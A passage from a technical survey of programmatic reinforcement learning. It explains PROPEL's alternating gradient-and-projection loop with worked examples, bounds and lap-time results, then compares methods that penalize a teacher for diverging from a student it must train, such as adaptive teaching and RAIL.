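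That last result seems to contradict the OMDT experiment, in which VIPER did badly on the same grid. But the two experiments used different teachers and scoring, and the later one allowed 16 leaves, twice as many, which was probably enough to handle the states the tree reached. DTPO also had 16 leaves but no teacher, and its search stopped at a much worse tree. A program better than the best copy often exists, but a search without a teacher may not find it.

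## How does PROPEL keep the teacher close to the program?

A fully trained teacher can settle on behaviour that no program can copy. PROPEL, the method in the 2019 paper by Verma and colleagues, instead starts from a program, lets a network improve it a little, looks for the program closest to the improved policy, and repeats. The first version of that paper, *Imitation-Projected Policy Gradient for Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), called the method IPPG. Rajabpour and colleagues say this training keeps the network from becoming "too different" from what the program can express.

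### The three procedures

PROPEL consists of a short main loop and two procedures, UPDATE and PROJECT:

```
PROPEL
1   π ← starting program
2   repeat T times:
3       h ← UPDATE(π)
4       π ← PROJECT(h)
5   return π

UPDATE(π)
6   f ← network with random weights
7   repeat m times:
8       f ← f − ηλ · ∇J(π + λf), with π held fixed
9   return h = π + λf

PROJECT(h)
10  D ← states from one run of h, with h's actions
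11  π ← program fitted to D
12  repeat M times:
13      D ← D plus states from one run of π, with h's actions
14      π ← program fitted to D
15  return π
```

The policy h is the teacher for one round. In a state s, it takes the action π(s) + λf(s), which is the program's action plus a small multiple of the network's output. If the program sets the throttle to 0.30, the network outputs 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the car gets a throttle of 0.35. The sum only makes sense when actions are numbers, so PROPEL is a method for continuous control.

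Line 8 is a policy-gradient step. It estimates from trial runs how the total cost changes with the network's weights, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the cost, with step size η. The program takes part in these runs but stays fixed, so its "if" statements don't need to be differentiated. For the car-racing experiments, Verma and colleagues used DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a standard algorithm for training networks with continuous actions.

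PROJECT is ordinary DAgger with h as the teacher. Lines 11 and 14 can use any method that fits a program to labelled states, and the experiments used the NDPS search for switched controllers and regression trees for tree policies. Because querying h takes little compute, the states collected in earlier rounds can stay in the dataset with new labels from the current h, which reduces the driving needed to collect new states.

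PROPEL can also start from a trained network, which it first projects into a program, and then continue the loop from that program. Stopping after this first projection is very close to running NDPS or VIPER, both of which Verma and colleagues call degenerate versions of PROPEL.

### What λ does

If the network's output always lies between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the throttle under h never differs from the program's by more than 0.1. So h drives roughly as the program does and reaches roughly the same states, and the next program has to learn only a small correction.

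Without a limit on the output, a small λ would slow the teacher's move away from the program but not limit how far it could go, because the network could learn larger outputs to compensate. Line 8 multiplies the step by λ, and line 9 multiplies the result by λ again, so each gradient step moves h by ηλ² times the gradient. The teacher stays close to the program as long as training stops after a limited number of steps.

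The update step comes from *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, which mixes a network with a fixed hand-designed controller. Its λ has the opposite meaning, since a larger value gives the controller more weight. The controller's share of the action is λ/(1 + λ) and the network's is 1/(1 + λ), so with λ = 4 the controller supplies 80%. The mixture was meant to make training more reliable. Policy-gradient estimates vary a lot from run to run, and mixing reduces the resulting variance in the policy by a factor of (1 + λ)², or 25 when λ = 4. It also biases the policy towards the controller, and this bias is larger the further the controller is from optimal.

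Each round, PROPEL replaces the controller with the program it has just found. If the programs improve, the policy that constrains the network also improves, and the bias matters less.

### An example with two states

A small calculation shows why the repeated projection helps. Suppose an agent visits two states in every run, whatever it does, and chooses a number in each, a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the second. The cost is

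J = a₁² + 9(a₂ − 1)².

A network can set the two numbers independently, so its best policy is (0, 1), which has a cost of 0. The program can't distinguish the two states, so it must use the same number a in both.

Fully training the network and then copying it gives the program closest to (0, 1). With an ordinary squared-error loss, that program is the average, a = 0.5, and its cost is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5.

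PROPEL's loop can continue from there. For simplicity, let each round consist of one exact gradient step of size 0.05 on the two actions, followed by an exact projection. The gradient of the cost is (2a₁, 18(a₂ − 1)). At (0.5, 0.5) it is (1, −9), so the step leads to (0.45, 0.95), and the average of these is 0.70. Later rounds work in the same way:

| Program a | Cost of the program | Teacher after the gradient step | Next program |
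|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | (0.45, 0.95) | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 1.30 | (0.63, 0.97) | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | (0.72, 0.98) | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.93 | (0.765, 0.985) | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | (0.81, 0.99) | 0.90 |

The distance to 0.90, the best program, halves every round. At 0.90, the network would still lower a₁ and raise a₂, but by equal amounts, so the changes cancel in the average.

At a = 0.5, the gradient step moves a₂ nine times as far as a₁ because a mistake in the second state is nine times as bad. The relative size of these changes shows which state matters more. By the time the network reaches (0, 1), both numbers have moved by 0.5, so the total changes no longer show this.

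The number of gradient steps between projections therefore affects the result. With the same step size, the loop settles at these programs:

| Gradient steps per projection | Final program a | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.77 |
| Until the network stops improving | 0.50 | 2.50 |

In practice, Verma and colleagues often take several gradient steps before projecting, since a single noisy step changes very little. Taking several steps is harmless if they are small enough.

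A tight limit on the network's output can't replace early stopping. Suppose λ is 0.1, the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and training runs until the teacher stops improving. From a = 0.5, the teacher ends at (0.4, 0.6), as far as it can go in each state. The average is 0.5 again, so the loop makes no progress even though the teacher always stays close to the program.

In this example, the projection can also reach 0.90 directly from the fully trained network if it gives errors in the second state nine times the weight. It then minimizes a² + 9(a − 1)², which is the cost function itself. This is the idea behind Q-DAgger's weights. It works perfectly here because the weights are exact and the agent's actions don't affect which states it visits.

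On a real road, the states reached depend on which program is driving, and such weights can favour a program that falls, as in the earlier example of the narrow road with cliffs. A teacher held close to a program that takes the long road probably can't drive the narrow road either, and its corrections would mostly concern how to drive the long one. PROPEL would then improve the safe program but would be slow to discover a different route that some other program could drive well.

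### The guarantee and its assumptions

The loop is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods for minimizing a function under a constraint. Each round takes a gradient step that ignores the constraint, then moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. Mirror descent can use different measures of distance. Verma and colleagues mainly use squared distance between actions, as in the example, which makes the method ordinary projected gradient descent on policies.

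Their main result compares the programs π₁, …, π_T from T rounds with π\*, the best program in the language:

E[ (1/T) Σₜ J(πₜ) ] − J(π\*) = O( σ√(1/T + ε) + β ).

Here, T is the number of rounds, not the number of steps in a run. The gradient estimates have variance of at most σ² and systematic error, or bias, of at most β. The projection error ε is the largest distance between the program the search returns and the exact projection of h.

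The argument is easiest to follow with exact gradients and projections. Let dₜ be the distance from πₜ to π\*, and G the largest size of the gradient. If J is convex, a gradient step of size η brings the policy closer to π\*, except for an overshoot of at most η²G². The projection can't undo this, because returning to a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, and π\* is inside it. Together,

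dₜ₊₁² ≤ dₜ² − 2η[J(πₜ) − J(π\*)] + η²G².

Summing over the T rounds cancels the intermediate distances, so the average excess cost is at most d₁²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. In the two-state example, the first step moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.95), which is 0.45 from the best program at (0.9, 0.9). The projection then reduces that distance to 0.28.

An inexact projection can add up to ε to the distance in each round. After division by 2η, this adds roughly ε/η times the largest distance between two programs to the average excess cost. Projection errors do more harm when the gradient steps are small, because the loop projects more often for the same progress. Large steps, however, amplify the noise in the gradient. Choosing η to best balance these two effects gives the square root in the bound.

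With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and no bias, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1. Projection errors don't accumulate from round to round, but even a small one has a noticeable effect.

Unlike the DAgger bound with its ε_N, this bound has no term for the representation gap, because it compares PROPEL's program with the best program, not the best network. If every program in the language is much worse than a good network, PROPEL can satisfy the bound and still have a large performance gap. The bound covers only the part of that gap due to imitation and search.

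The bound depends on strong assumptions. J has to be convex over policies, which fails in driving whenever a car can pass an obstacle on either side, because a policy that averages the two steering angles hits the obstacle. The set of programs also has to be convex. Verma and colleagues note that random mixtures of programs form a convex set, but PROPEL returns a single program. The bound also applies to the average over all rounds, whereas the algorithm returns the last program.

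A small ε is hard to guarantee. Verma and colleagues show that enough DAgger runs make ε small, assuming that the imitation loss is convex and that programs are differentiable in their constants. Neither condition holds for a search over program structures. If the search gets stuck, as the greedy tree learner did on the "exactly one of x and y" policy, more runs don't reduce the error.

The paper also analyses λ with the bound O(λσ√(1/T + ε) + λ²L²), where L measures how quickly the gradient of the cost changes between policies. This bound is smallest at λ = 0, which would switch the network off and leave the starting program unchanged. The simplified bound omits a term from the proof that grows as 1/λ. The formula therefore supports the claim that a smaller λ reduces noise, but it doesn't determine how small λ should be.

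### Lap times on five tracks

The main experiments used TORCS. PROPEL started from a slow PID controller written by hand, and Verma and colleagues compared it with NDPS and VIPER. The first version of the paper gave these lap times in seconds:

| Driver | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 312.92 | 322.59 | 244.19 | 340.29 | 402.89 |
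| DDPG network | 75.69 | 87.19 | 104.01 | crash | crash |
| NDPS | 106.26 | 130.86 | 158.87 | crash | crash |
| PROPEL, switched controllers | 94.86 | 116.41 | 148.72 | 118.32 | 234.03 |
| VIPER | 78.32 | 86.73 | 105.71 | crash | crash |
| PROPEL, trees | 72.38 | 81.62 | 99.96 | 107.46 | 222.14 |

PROPEL beat the corresponding copying method on every track. Its trees were also faster than the network on the three tracks the network could finish, so the loop improved the policy more than restricting it to a tree hurt it.

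The comparison on Aalborg has a flaw. The 2019 table is supposed to show the best of three laps, but its NDPS time of 158.87 seconds is identical to the 2:38.87 in the 2018 paper, which was an average over three laps. The number was probably carried over, in which case part of the ten-second difference on that track comes from comparing an average with a best lap.

The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper by Verma and colleagues and published three reviews of it, two of which criticised the experiments. One reviewer thought a single main environment was not enough and wanted an explanation of why projecting is easier than searching for a program directly. Another asked how many random seeds the experiments used, which network NDPS and VIPER had copied, and whether PROPEL could start from a DDPG network and improve on it. This reviewer remained unconvinced after the response and kept a score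 of 5, but accepted that the paper might be published. The third reviewer liked the work but complained that it ignored earlier uses of mirror descent in reinforcement learning.

The final version repeated the experiments with 25 seeds and reported the median lap time and the share of seeds that ended in a crash. On G-Track, PROPEL's median lap time with switched controllers was 93.67 seconds, 13% shorter than NDPS's 108.25. With trees, it was 78.33 seconds, 6% shorter than VIPER's 83.60.

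### How much of the gain comes from the starting point?

NDPS and VIPER crashed in the same share of runs as the DDPG networks they copied. If a network never learned to finish a lap, its copy didn't finish either. PROPEL started from a controller that was slow but completed every track, and since h stays close to the program, training began near a safe policy. The difference in crash rates therefore reflects both PROPEL's training loop and its starting controller.

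DDPG is an unreliable starting point on these tracks. When Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the DDPG training on TORCS, with a reward that encouraged slower driving, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap on the easier track, and 4 of 15 did so on Aalborg, the harder one.

An appendix to the final version of the paper by Verma and colleagues separates the two differences by starting PROPEL from DDPG networks:

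| PROPEL started from DDPG | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched controllers, median lap (s) | 97.76 | 108.06 | 140.48 | crash | crash |
| Switched controllers, seeds that crashed | 12% | 8% | 48% | 68% | 92% |
| Trees, median lap (s) | 78.47 | 85.46 | crash | crash | crash |
| Trees, seeds that crashed | 16% | 4% | 56% | 68% | 92% |

"Crash" as a lap time means that more than half the seeds crashed.

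Most of the improvement in speed on G-Track comes from the loop. NDPS and this version of PROPEL both start from a DDPG network, and the loop reduces the lap time from 108.25 to 97.76 seconds. Starting from the controller instead reduces it by another four seconds. For trees, the loop accounts for 5.1 of the 5.3 seconds saved. Differences of a few seconds may be noise, because TORCS can give different results even with the same seed, but this is the best evidence that repeated projection produces faster programs than a single projection.

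On the harder tracks, whether the car finishes at all depends on the starting point. With a DDPG start, most seeds crashed on Ruudskogen and nearly all on Alpine-2, where the controller-started versions in the first table finished. This is the downside of keeping the teacher close to the program. If the first program can't get round the track, small changes to it often can't either, and the loop can't jump to a very different policy.

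Starting from a good network can still produce faster laps than starting from the hand-written controller. On E-Road, the switched controllers that started from DDPG had a median lap of 108.06 seconds, compared with 116.41 for the program that started from the hand-written controller in the first version of the paper. On Aalborg, the times were 140.48 and 148.72 seconds. Starting from the hand-written controller seems to improve reliability but make laps somewhat slower, although these comparisons mix a median over 25 seeds with an earlier experiment whose number of seeds is unknown.

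Two classic tasks, also with 25 seeds, complicate the picture. Scores are average rewards:

| Policy | Mountain Car, continuous | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 0.6 | −876 |
| DDPG network | 97.2 | −133 |
| NDPS | 67.0 | −436 |
| PROPEL, switched controllers | 95.6 | −188 |
| VIPER | 64.9 | −394 |
| PROPEL, trees | 96.6 | −139 |

The starting controllers were poor on both tasks, so a good start can't explain PROPEL's high scores. PROPEL nearly matched the network in both program languages, which means the languages could express good policies and most of the loss in NDPS and VIPER came from imitation and search.

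However, VIPER's score on Mountain Car is surprisingly low. In the experiments by Marton and colleagues described earlier, distilled trees of depth five earned 97 on the continuous version of the task, slightly more than the network they imitated. Verma and colleagues ended each run after 200 steps, which may have made the task harder. If that doesn't explain the low score, the baseline was weak, and a better tuned one would have left PROPEL little to improve.

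The reviewer also asked whether PROPEL can learn a task from a program that does nothing useful and gives no hint of a solution. These experiments don't answer that, because each started with either a working controller or a trained network. The Mountain Car controller, which scored 0.6, comes closest to such a program.

### Later uses of the method

The most direct successor is REVEL, by Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. It adapts the loop to training that must never enter an unsafe state. The program g is a shield, which takes over when the network's choice might be dangerous:

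```
h(s) = if every state that f(s) could lead to lies in φ
       then f(s)
       else g(s)
```

Here φ is a set of safe states that the agent can never leave while g is in control, even under the worst conditions that a model of the environment allows. A proof tool must verify this for g, but never has to analyse the network f.

In each round, REVEL first uses DAgger to train a network to imitate the current shield. It then improves the network by policy gradient while g and φ stay fixed. Finally, it projects h to a new shield made of linear controllers, one per region. To do this, it repeatedly cuts a region in two, fits a provably safe linear controller to h on each side, and keeps the cut if the new shield is closer to h.

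REVEL thus holds the network back in a different way from PROPEL. There is no small λ, and the network may choose any action that passes the safety test. This adds a term to the regret bound, which becomes

O( σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L·ζ ),

where ζ bounds the probability that the shield has to act, and L again measures how quickly the gradient changes. Whenever the shield acts, the network's own choice has no effect, so the network learns nothing from that step. The proof also assumes a convex cost.

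In one comparison, Anderson and colleagues avoided PROPEL's problem with starting points by running REVEL against a version that kept the original shield throughout. Both began with the same hand-written program. Updating the shield improved performance on 4 of 10 tasks, with large gains on two of them. Because REVEL returns h with the network still in it, these results show that the loop improves the combined policy, but they don't measure how well the program would do alone.

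They also measured how long the projection takes. On eight of the ten tasks, updating the shield took between 74% and 97% of the training time. On a two-dimensional road task with noise, it took about seven hours, while updating the network took 16 minutes. Much of that time goes to proving safety, which PROPEL doesn't do during training. But any version of the loop has to search for a program in every round, whereas NDPS and VIPER finish after one projection.

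More recent papers mostly cite PROPEL as background. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents PROPEL's two versions, one with switched controllers and one with trees, alongside NDPS and VIPER. Rajabpour and colleagues reconsidered the claims about transfer to new tracks, but in their new TORCS experiments they retrained networks and did not rerun PROPEL.

Newer methods tend to leave out the alternation. Hu and colleagues push their smooth mixture of programs towards a single program during training, so there is no separate teacher to project. *EliteTable* (2026) revises policies' source code directly. It mentions guidance from a trained network as an alternative, but does not give a matched comparison of how efficiently the two approaches learn.

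## In what other ways can a teacher be held to what its student can copy?

PROPEL keeps its teacher close to the program by stopping the network's training early. Most other methods let the teacher train for longer but charge it for acting differently from its student. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, state the idea most directly. Their teacher minimizes

J(teacher) + λ · D(teacher, student).

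In papers that express the objective as a reward, the teacher maximizes its reward minus λ · D, where D measures how much the teacher's and student's actions differ in the states the teacher visits, and λ sets how heavily differences are penalized. For policies that choose actions partly at random, D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both policies give every action the same probability and grows as the student gives less probability to the actions the teacher takes. In a variant, D measures the teacher's distance from the program language as a whole, for instance by the size of the tree needed to copy the teacher.

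### Choosing the weight

The two-state example used for PROPEL also shows what λ does. The cost is a₁² + 9(a₂ − 1)², the network can choose the two numbers separately, and the program must use one number a for both. The best program is a = 0.9, with a cost of 0.9. Suppose that in each round the teacher fully minimizes

a₁² + 9(a₂ − 1)² + λ[(a₁ − a)² + (a₂ − a)²],

where a is the current program, and that the next program is the average of a₁ and a₂. The teacher chooses a₁ = λa/(1 + λ) and a₂ = (9 + λa)/(9 + λ). The loop settles where their average equals a, which is at a = 9(1 + λ)/(18 + 10λ).

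| Weight λ | Final program a | Cost | Rounds needed to halve the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | arrives in one round |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.56 | less than 1 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 15 |

When the weight λ is zero, the program has no influence on the teacher, and the full gap between them returns. A larger weight leads to a better program but takes more rounds, each of which includes a program search. As λ grows without limit, the teacher becomes a copy of its student, so imitating it no longer improves the program.

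In the example, the agent visits the same states whatever it does. When actions affect the route, the penalty can also change where the teacher goes. Take the two roads from the discussion of Q-values, where only the teacher can drive the short road between the cliffs and the long road takes 5 minutes more. Suppose the best program differs from the teacher by one unit of D at each of 20 steps on the short road and matches it on the long one. The penalty on the short road is then 20λ, so the teacher prefers the long road when λ exceeds 0.25. Its label at the fork is then the long road, which a program can follow safely. The teacher still has to discover the long road during training.

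Kahn and colleagues choose the weight λ by starting at zero and increasing it until the teacher's own cost begins to rise. A fairly broad range of values worked in their experiments.

### Guided policy search

The penalty comes from guided policy search, a family of methods for training neural networks to control robots. The teacher is a trajectory optimizer, which plans a sequence of movements for one starting position at a time. In an early version, described in *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013), the network first copies samples from good trajectories and then improves by trial and error, guided by those samples. In the version described in *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (2015), the teacher minimizes the task's cost plus a penalty for deviating from what the network would do.

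In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) used this approach to teach a real robot to screw a cap onto a bottle and place a coat hanger on a rack. The teachers were linear controllers that were given the objects' positions, while the student was a network with 92,000 weights that received camera images. Training alternated between the two, adjusting the teachers so that the student could reproduce their data. In *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, Montgomery (2016) showed that fitting the network acts as an inexact projection. Verma and colleagues analyse PROPEL in much the same way.

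PLATO uses the penalty only to choose which states the training data come from. A penalized teacher flies a simulated drone through canyons and forests, and a second teacher without the penalty labels the states it visits. The data therefore cover states the student is likely to reach, though the student never flies during training. Kahn and colleagues recorded fewer than one crash per training round on average, while DAgger crashed much more often once the student had more control. PLATO does not reduce a representation gap, because the labels still come from an unrestricted teacher.

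Coaching, by contrast, changes the labels. He, Daumé and Eisner, in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, address teachers whose ability goes well beyond the learner's policy space. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), the coach labels each state with the action that maximizes

λ · (the student's score for the action) − (the action's cost).

Suppose the best action has a loss of 0 and a student score of 0.1, and an easier action has a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.9. The coach recommends the easier action while λ is above 0.25 and the best action once λ falls below that. Lowering λ during training suits a student that learns slowly. But if the program can never express the best action, the original gap returns by the end of training, when the coach recommends that action.

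### Adaptive teaching for state machines

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar penalty to a teacher whose student is a state machine. The student can't learn from separate state-action pairs alone, because the labels don't show which mode it is in, so the paper's method, adaptive teaching, fits it to whole trajectories.

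Their main example is the car leaving a tight parking space, described earlier. Training uses spaces of 12 to 13.5 metres between the parked cars and testing uses 11 to 12 metres, where the car must move back and forth more often. The finished program is:

```
mode 1: velocity  2.4, steering  0.35   (forward, left)
        → mode 2 when the gap in front ≤ 0.31
        → mode 3 when x ≤ −1.13
mode 2: velocity −2.0, steering −0.09   (backward, right)
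        → mode 1 when the gap behind ≤ 0.33
mode 3: velocity  1.6, steering −0.35   (forward, right)
        → stop when θ ≤ 1.58
```

Here x is the car's sideways position and θ is its heading. The last threshold is almost exactly a right angle in radians, so the car stops when it is parallel to the lane. Modes 1 and 2 can alternate any number of times, so the program can work in tighter spaces than those used for training.

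The teacher is an optimizer that knows the car's equations of motion. For each starting state, it computes a plan made of segments, each with a fixed velocity, steering angle and duration. A plan has no loops or tests and works only for the starting state it was made for. Teacher and student have these objectives:

teacher: for each starting state, find the plan τ that maximizes λ·R(τ) + log p(τ | π)

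student: find the state machine π that maximizes the sum of log p(τ | π) over the teacher's plans.

R(τ) is the reward, which is 0 if the car gets out safely and negative otherwise. p(τ | π) is the probability that the current state machine would produce the plan. During training, the state machine draws its constants at random around their current values so that nearby plans have a positive probability. The weight λ here multiplies the reward instead of the penalty, so a larger value lets the teacher depart further from the state machine. Inala and colleagues used λ = 100 throughout, which is equivalent to a weight of 1/100 on similarity.

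Both steps are meant to increase the same total, λ·R(τ) + log p(τ | π) summed over the starting states. The teacher changes the plans, and the student changes the program. If the searches were exact and the starting states stayed the same, the total would never fall from one round to the next, but the actual searches are approximate, so this isn't guaranteed.

Computing p(τ | π) exactly is too hard, so the teacher begins each round by sampling plans from the current state machine and keeping the ten with the best combination of probability and reward. It then improves a new plan by gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from those ten.

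Next, the algorithm estimates which segments belong to the same mode. It gives each segment a probability of belonging to each mode, based on how well the segment's action and duration fit that mode. It then sets each mode's action to the average of the segments' actions, weighted by these probabilities. If two segments have steering angles of 0.30 and 0.40 and belong to mode 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the new angle is (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.40)/1.5 = 0.34. The algorithm repeats both steps several times.

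Finally, the student needs switching conditions. The condition for going from mode 1 to mode 2 should first become true when the forward segments end. Suppose the forward segments in three plans end when the gap in front is 0.29, 0.31 and 0.33, but at different positions along the road. A test on the gap then fits all three plans, while a test on position fits only one. The algorithm starts from a condition that always holds and grows it into a small decision tree. At each step it tries every sensor reading with both "≤" and "≥", fits the threshold numerically and keeps the best test.

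Inala and colleagues illustrate two rounds with two starting states. The teacher earned the full reward of 0 in both rounds, while the student's reward rose from −0.30 to −0.15 for one state and from −0.36 to −0.04 for the other. The teacher could move towards the student without losing reward because more than one plan solved the task.

They tested the method on six main tasks and measured the share of 1,000 runs that reached the goal safely. Under the harder test conditions, the state machines succeeded in every run on four tasks. On the other two, a simulated drone sometimes crashed near the end of an obstacle course twice as long as the training course. Networks trained by reinforcement learning mostly did well in training but poorly in testing, though they also generalized on Pendulum, Swimmer and two additional tasks. The comparison somewhat favours adaptive teaching, because its teacher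 had a model of the environment and the networks did not. Rajabpour and colleagues later reran the parking task and questioned the comparison.

No experiment removes the similarity term, so the results don't show how much the teacher's adaptation contributes. Inala and colleagues tried optimizing the state machine directly, without a teacher, but on the six main tasks this usually failed even in training, with up to two hours on ten threads. A teacher is therefore useful here, but one that planned in segments and ignored the student might have been enough. The improvement in the two-round illustration suggests that adaptation helps, although the student's additional round of fitting may also have contributed.

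### Networks that a small tree can copy

A penalty can also make a network easier to copy without being designed for a particular student. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduce one such penalty, tree regularization, in *Beyond Sparsity*. During training, they fit a decision tree to the network's current predictions and compute the average number of tests an example passes through. Training minimizes the network's prediction error plus λ times this average.

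The number of tests has no useful gradient, because a tree changes in jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to predict that number from the first network's weights, and use the gradient of the prediction. They retrain the second network as the first one changes.

The tasks were to make predictions about patients with sepsis or HIV and to recognize speech sounds. When the trees had to be small, the tree-regularized networks predicted better than networks with standard penalties, and usually better than decision trees trained directly on the data. But these scores measure the networks' predictions, and the trees that people would read matched those predictions on 81% to 93% of test examples. In a control task, that much disagreement could compound over a run.

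One of their models resembles PROPEL's teacher because it adds a penalized network to a simpler statistical model that people can inspect. In predicting which patients need a ventilator, it was as accurate as a network alone, and its tree needed 28 tests per example instead of 60.

Some networks are hard to copy with any single small tree. For these, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) divides the inputs into regions that make sense to people and encourages the network to resemble a small tree in each region. The result is close to a switched program whose outer conditions a person has written.

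### Students with fewer sensors

In more recent work on robots, the teacher receives the exact positions of objects, while the student has only a camera or a few sensors. The student is a neural network, so the gap comes from missing information rather than the limits of a programming language.

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's action distributions from the teacher's reward at every step, which encourages the teacher to avoid states where the student can't tell what to do. It also uses the gradient of the divergence to change the teacher's actions in the states the teacher does visit. Producing the student's camera image at every step would be slow, so an additional network predicts the student's action from the teacher's inputs.

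In one task, a short path to the goal leads through lava. The teacher can tell the path from the lava, but to the student both are occupied cells. An ordinary teacher takes the path, and students trained to copy it fail. The penalized teacher walks around the lava, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

The gains were smaller in a task where a drone had to avoid pillars. Every teacher succeeded in over 98% of attempts, but a student trained with DAgger succeeded in 8%. Letting teacher and student share their final layer raised this to 38%, and adding both uses of the KL divergence raised it to 46%. With three training runs per method and standard deviations of 11 and 4 points, the increase from 38% to 46% could be partly luck.

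Messikommer and colleagues also varied the weight of the reward penalty when training a robot arm to open a drawer. The other use of the KL divergence stayed on. The table gives the student's success rate over five training runs, with standard deviations:

| Weight of the penalty | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% ± 8 |
| 0.025 | 95% ± 3 |
| 0.05 | 88% ± 7 |
| 0.075 | 77% ± 18 |
| 0.1 | 81% ± 20 |

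A small penalty worked better than none, while larger penalties helped less and made results vary more between runs. Messikommer and colleagues describe the method as robust to the penalty's weight, but Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, call the weight difficult to tune.

An alternative published in May 2026 keeps the reward unchanged and restricts the information the teacher can use. Two encoder networks turn the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers called codes. Training makes the codes similar when both observations come from the same moment and different otherwise. Information found only in the teacher's observations doesn't help to match the codes, so it tends to disappear from them. The policy receives only the codes. It trains on the teacher's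 codes and then runs on the student's, with no separate imitation step.

In TunnelVision, the grid where the student sees only three cells ahead, this student succeeded in 100% of runs, compared with 72% for the penalty method and 19% for plain copying. In CollectHealth, where an agent with a camera collects boxes in a room, the figures were 98%, 51% and 47%.

RAIL, from November 2026, develops the same method and adds two tasks. In Corners, the agent has to reach one of four corners, and only the teacher knows which. In QuarterCheetah, a running robot's student sees only half of each image. Mammadov and colleagues report success rates for the first three tasks and reward for the last:

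| How the student learned | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Penalized teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| RAIL, rewards also train the encoders | 28% | 18% | 71% | 1,899 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

The fourth row shows why the method must keep the reward from training the encoders. Otherwise, the encoders learn to pass on the teacher's private information, and the student can't use the resulting policy.

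Corners is hard for the penalty method even though the teacher loses little reward by ignoring the target. On the 9 × 9 grid, going straight to the target takes 4 steps and visiting the corners in turn takes 16 on average. At 0.01 per step, the difference is about 0.12, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the target. The penalized teacher probably doesn't find the tour of the corners because it would first have to pass through policies that are slower but still hard to copy. RAIL's teacher can't see the target, so it has to search from the start.

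When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students matching information, DAgger and the penalty method closed most or all of the gap on every task. On QuarterCheetah, however, the penalized student earned 1,720 and the DAgger student 2,100, so a penalty can reduce reward even when it has little to fix.

### Which parts should work for programs?

Missing sensors should be easier to handle when the student is a program. RAIL has to learn which information the teacher and student share, because nobody can list everything a network could extract from an image. A programming language already defines which readings its programs can use, so an engineer can train the teacher on those readings alone. A Karel teacher, for example, would receive only the answers to tests such as "front is clear". Replacing these readings with a learned encoding would make the program hard to interpret, since few people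 could understand a test on the 17th of 64 unnamed numbers.

Restricting the teacher's inputs doesn't stop it from using slanted boundaries or learning a policy that takes a huge tree to copy. Penalizing the teacher for differing from the program might, and most of this method works well with programs. It needs only the program's action in each state the teacher visits, which is quick to compute. As in PROPEL, the program stays fixed while the gradient changes the teacher. The KL divergence needs adjusting because it can be infinite for deterministic programs, as the log loss can. One remedy is to use random constants like those used by Inala and colleagues, and another, for continuous actions, is to use squared distance.

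Shared layers, which brought most of the improvement in the drone task, have no obvious counterpart in a program. Joint training may also be less stable when the student is a program. A neural student changes gradually, whereas a new program search can return a program with a different structure and suddenly change which actions the penalty discourages.

None of the papers on missing sensors tests a program as the student, and the experiments on tree regularization include no control tasks. Adaptive teaching combines a penalty with a program, but only at one penalty weight, λ. A direct test would vary only λ, including λ = 0, and keep the rest of the teacher's training and the program search the same.

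## Can the program be trained without a fixed teacher?

PROPEL and the penalty methods keep the teacher's behavior close to the student's, but they still choose programs largely by how closely they copy the teacher. Qiu and Zhu argue for choosing programs by reward alone, because the program that best imitates a network may perform badly. Without a teacher, however, the search has to deal with the fact that a program's structure has no gradient to follow, which is what made a teacher attractive in the first place, and each way around this problem has drawbacks.

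### Blending every program into one

In Qiu and Zhu's grammar, an unfinished program E can become either a controller or a conditional. During training, their method doesn't choose between the options. It computes the action from each and mixes them:

E(s) = Σₖ pₖ · Eₖ(s), where pₖ = exp(wₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ).

Eₖ(s) is the action from option k in state s, and wₖ is an adjustable weight. The formula for pₖ, called the softmax, turns any set of weights into positive shares that add up to 1. Weights of 0 for the controller and 1 for the conditional give shares of 27% and 73%.

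An ordinary "if" jumps from one branch to the other, so the method uses a smooth version:

(if B then C else E)(s) = σ(B(s)) · C(s) + (1 − σ(B(s))) · E(s).

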